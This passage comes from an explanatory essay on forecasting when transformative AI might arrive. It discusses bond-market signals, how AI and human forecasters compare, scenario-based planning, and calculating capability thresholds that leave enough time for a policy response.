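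Critics doubt that investors would behave as the equation assumes. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if growth brought treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might value money after the transformation more than money today, and so save more. People who expected AI to take their jobs would also have a reason to save. Those who feared extinction might save and spend as usual, since their savings would matter only if they survived. If investors gave some weight to a long stagnation as well as to transformative AI, the two expectations could partly offset each other.

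Competition for wealth could have the opposite effect. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world in which AI takes over workers' jobs and households control its labour in proportion to the wealth they hold when it arrives, so they compete to build up wealth before then. In Maresca's main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before AI arrives, compared with about 3% without this competition. The result depends on households expecting wealth to buy a share of AI labour, but it shows how much the prediction changes with the assumed effects of AI.

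Investors could also be wrong. A trader who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors change their minds, without waiting for transformative AI. This is an advantage over a prediction market that pays out in 2050, and a reason to expect some traders to correct an obvious mistake. But the trader has to predict when others will change their minds, and could run out of money first. Bond markets therefore share a weakness with reciprocal scoring, since both reward people for anticipating what others will believe.

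A rise in real rates wouldn't prove that investors expect explosive growth, because companies borrowing heavily to build data centres could raise rates without anyone expecting it. Sarma and colleagues treat investment of more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure as a separate sign of what companies expect. They warn that a company may spend mainly because it fears falling behind a competitor, and that the boldest forecasts often come from the companies that invest the most.

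### Forecasts from AI systems

AI forecasters could remove one source of delay, because they can revise thousands of forecasts as soon as news appears. They have also improved quickly. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth.

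The most recent comparison suggests that the best human and AI forecasters are about equally good. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual AI system.

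In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found near-equality between AI systems and superforecasters on its ForecastBench test, where a system from Cassi AI ranked first. This evidence is less direct because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for difficulty. In spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that the questions resolved by then were mostly short-term. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the point applies to any new test, since long-term questions take longer to resolve.

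Some AI systems have also done well by copying market prices. ForecastBench gives them the current market price for some questions, and its managers found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the prices they were given, and that none had reliably beaten them. Other AI systems have made money by betting against markets. One developer of the forecasting system Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, although a winner picked out from many bettors may have been partly lucky.

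Copying a market's forecast works well for an election but would help little with transformative AI, where the market itself may be uninformed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts expect gradual improvement, but until someone measures it, policymakers have little reason to trust AI forecasts of what a particular policy would do.

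Developers can speed up an AI's learning by giving it only the information available on some past date, then scoring its forecasts of what followed. This provides thousands of practice questions without waiting, as long as the AI hasn't learned the answers in training. People can't practice on recent events in the same way because they can't forget what happened. But practice on the past may not prepare an AI for a period in which machines do most of the research.

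An AI forecaster also can't react to information that a company keeps secret. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations they study, but many AI forecasting systems run on models from the companies whose progress they would forecast.

### Plans that don't need a date

People often have to make decisions before they can agree on a forecast. They can write several scenarios and plan for each. Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planning, in which officials prepare for a serious attack even if they think it unlikely.

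Researchers at RAND developed a more systematic version called robust decision making. They test each plan in many simulated futures, find the futures in which it does badly, and then look for a plan that does reasonably well in most of the futures. A small example uses three plans, three futures and invented costs, which include any damage done by AI.

| Plan | AI transforms society in 2028 | In 2040 | Not this century |
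|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for more evidence | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Build testing and response capacity now | 50 | 8 | 5 |
| Impose emergency restrictions now | 30 | 40 | 40 |

No plan is best in every future, but building capacity never costs more than 20 above the best plan, while waiting can cost 70 more and emergency restrictions 40 more. Building capacity also has the lowest expected cost for any chance of transformation in 2028 between 10% and 60%, however the remaining probability is divided between the other futures. Two officials who put that chance at 10% and 60% could therefore choose the same plan, and a better forecast would help them only if it moved one of their estimates outside this range.

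The conclusion depends on the invented costs and on whether the list includes the futures that matter. Analysts can vary the costs to see when the choice changes, but they can't test a plan against a future nobody has imagined.

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI policy. They recommend investing in technical expertise, testing and international contacts because these would be useful in almost any future. The case for other policies depends on timing. Imposing strict safety rules now makes most sense if transformative AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if change will be gradual.

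A common argument for preparing early is that doing too little would be far worse than doing too much. This argument can justify almost any precaution if someone imagines a large enough disaster. Early regulation also has drawbacks, which are easy to overlook because nobody can count the companies and discoveries it prevented. This is a good reason to prefer preparations that have other uses. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, though, that many of those preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines.

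### Setting a threshold early enough

A government or company can also decide in advance how it will respond when a measurement reaches a certain level. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They warn against responses that start automatically, because people find it hard to choose the right threshold and often disagree about what crossing it means. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on difficult tests without a dramatic change in policy.

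That history also supports the opposite conclusion, because people who don't commit themselves beforehand can always decide that the latest result isn't important enough to act on. A reasonable compromise is to commit to an urgent review if results reach one level and to specific action if they reach a higher one.

The threshold has to be well below the dangerous level, because capability keeps growing while people wait for a measurement and prepare a response. Suppose capability doubles every D months, a measurement takes L months to arrive, and a response takes R months to put into effect. By the same arithmetic as for the observation lag, people should start to act when the reported capability reaches

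threshold = dangerous level / 2^((L + R)/D)

Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. The table gives the reported horizon at which the response has to begin.

| Doubling time | Measurement takes 3 months and response 9 | Measurement takes 1 month and response 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 610 hours | 1,350 hours |
| 4 months | 250 hours | 1,000 hours |
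| 2 months | 31 hours | 500 hours |
| 1 month | half an hour | 125 hours |

With a doubling time of two months and a total delay of a year, the threshold would be 31 hours. Recent models can reportedly manage tasks that take a working week, so the response would already be overdue. If people could measure and respond within four months, they could wait until the horizon reached 500 hours. Quick responses require trained staff, legal powers and agreed procedures, so the general preparations that Sarma and colleagues recommend would also let people wait for better evidence before taking drastic action.

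Sarma and colleagues consider yearly assessments too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s. They suggest monitoring many signals continuously, including how much research AI does inside companies. Frequent measurement also helps with the hardest part of setting a threshold, which is that the doubling time, D, may change. If capability doubles every four months, a threshold of 250 hours leaves the year needed to measure and respond before capability reaches 2,000 hours. If the doubling time falls to two months without anyone noticing, the same threshold leaves only six months.

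It is therefore safer to calculate the threshold from the shortest doubling time that seems plausible, but this causes more false alarms, which are disruptive if each one stops a company's research for months. The company can take less disruptive steps at a low threshold, such as more frequent tests, tighter security or a briefing for legislators, and pause training only at a higher one. It can pause quickly if it has already practised doing so.
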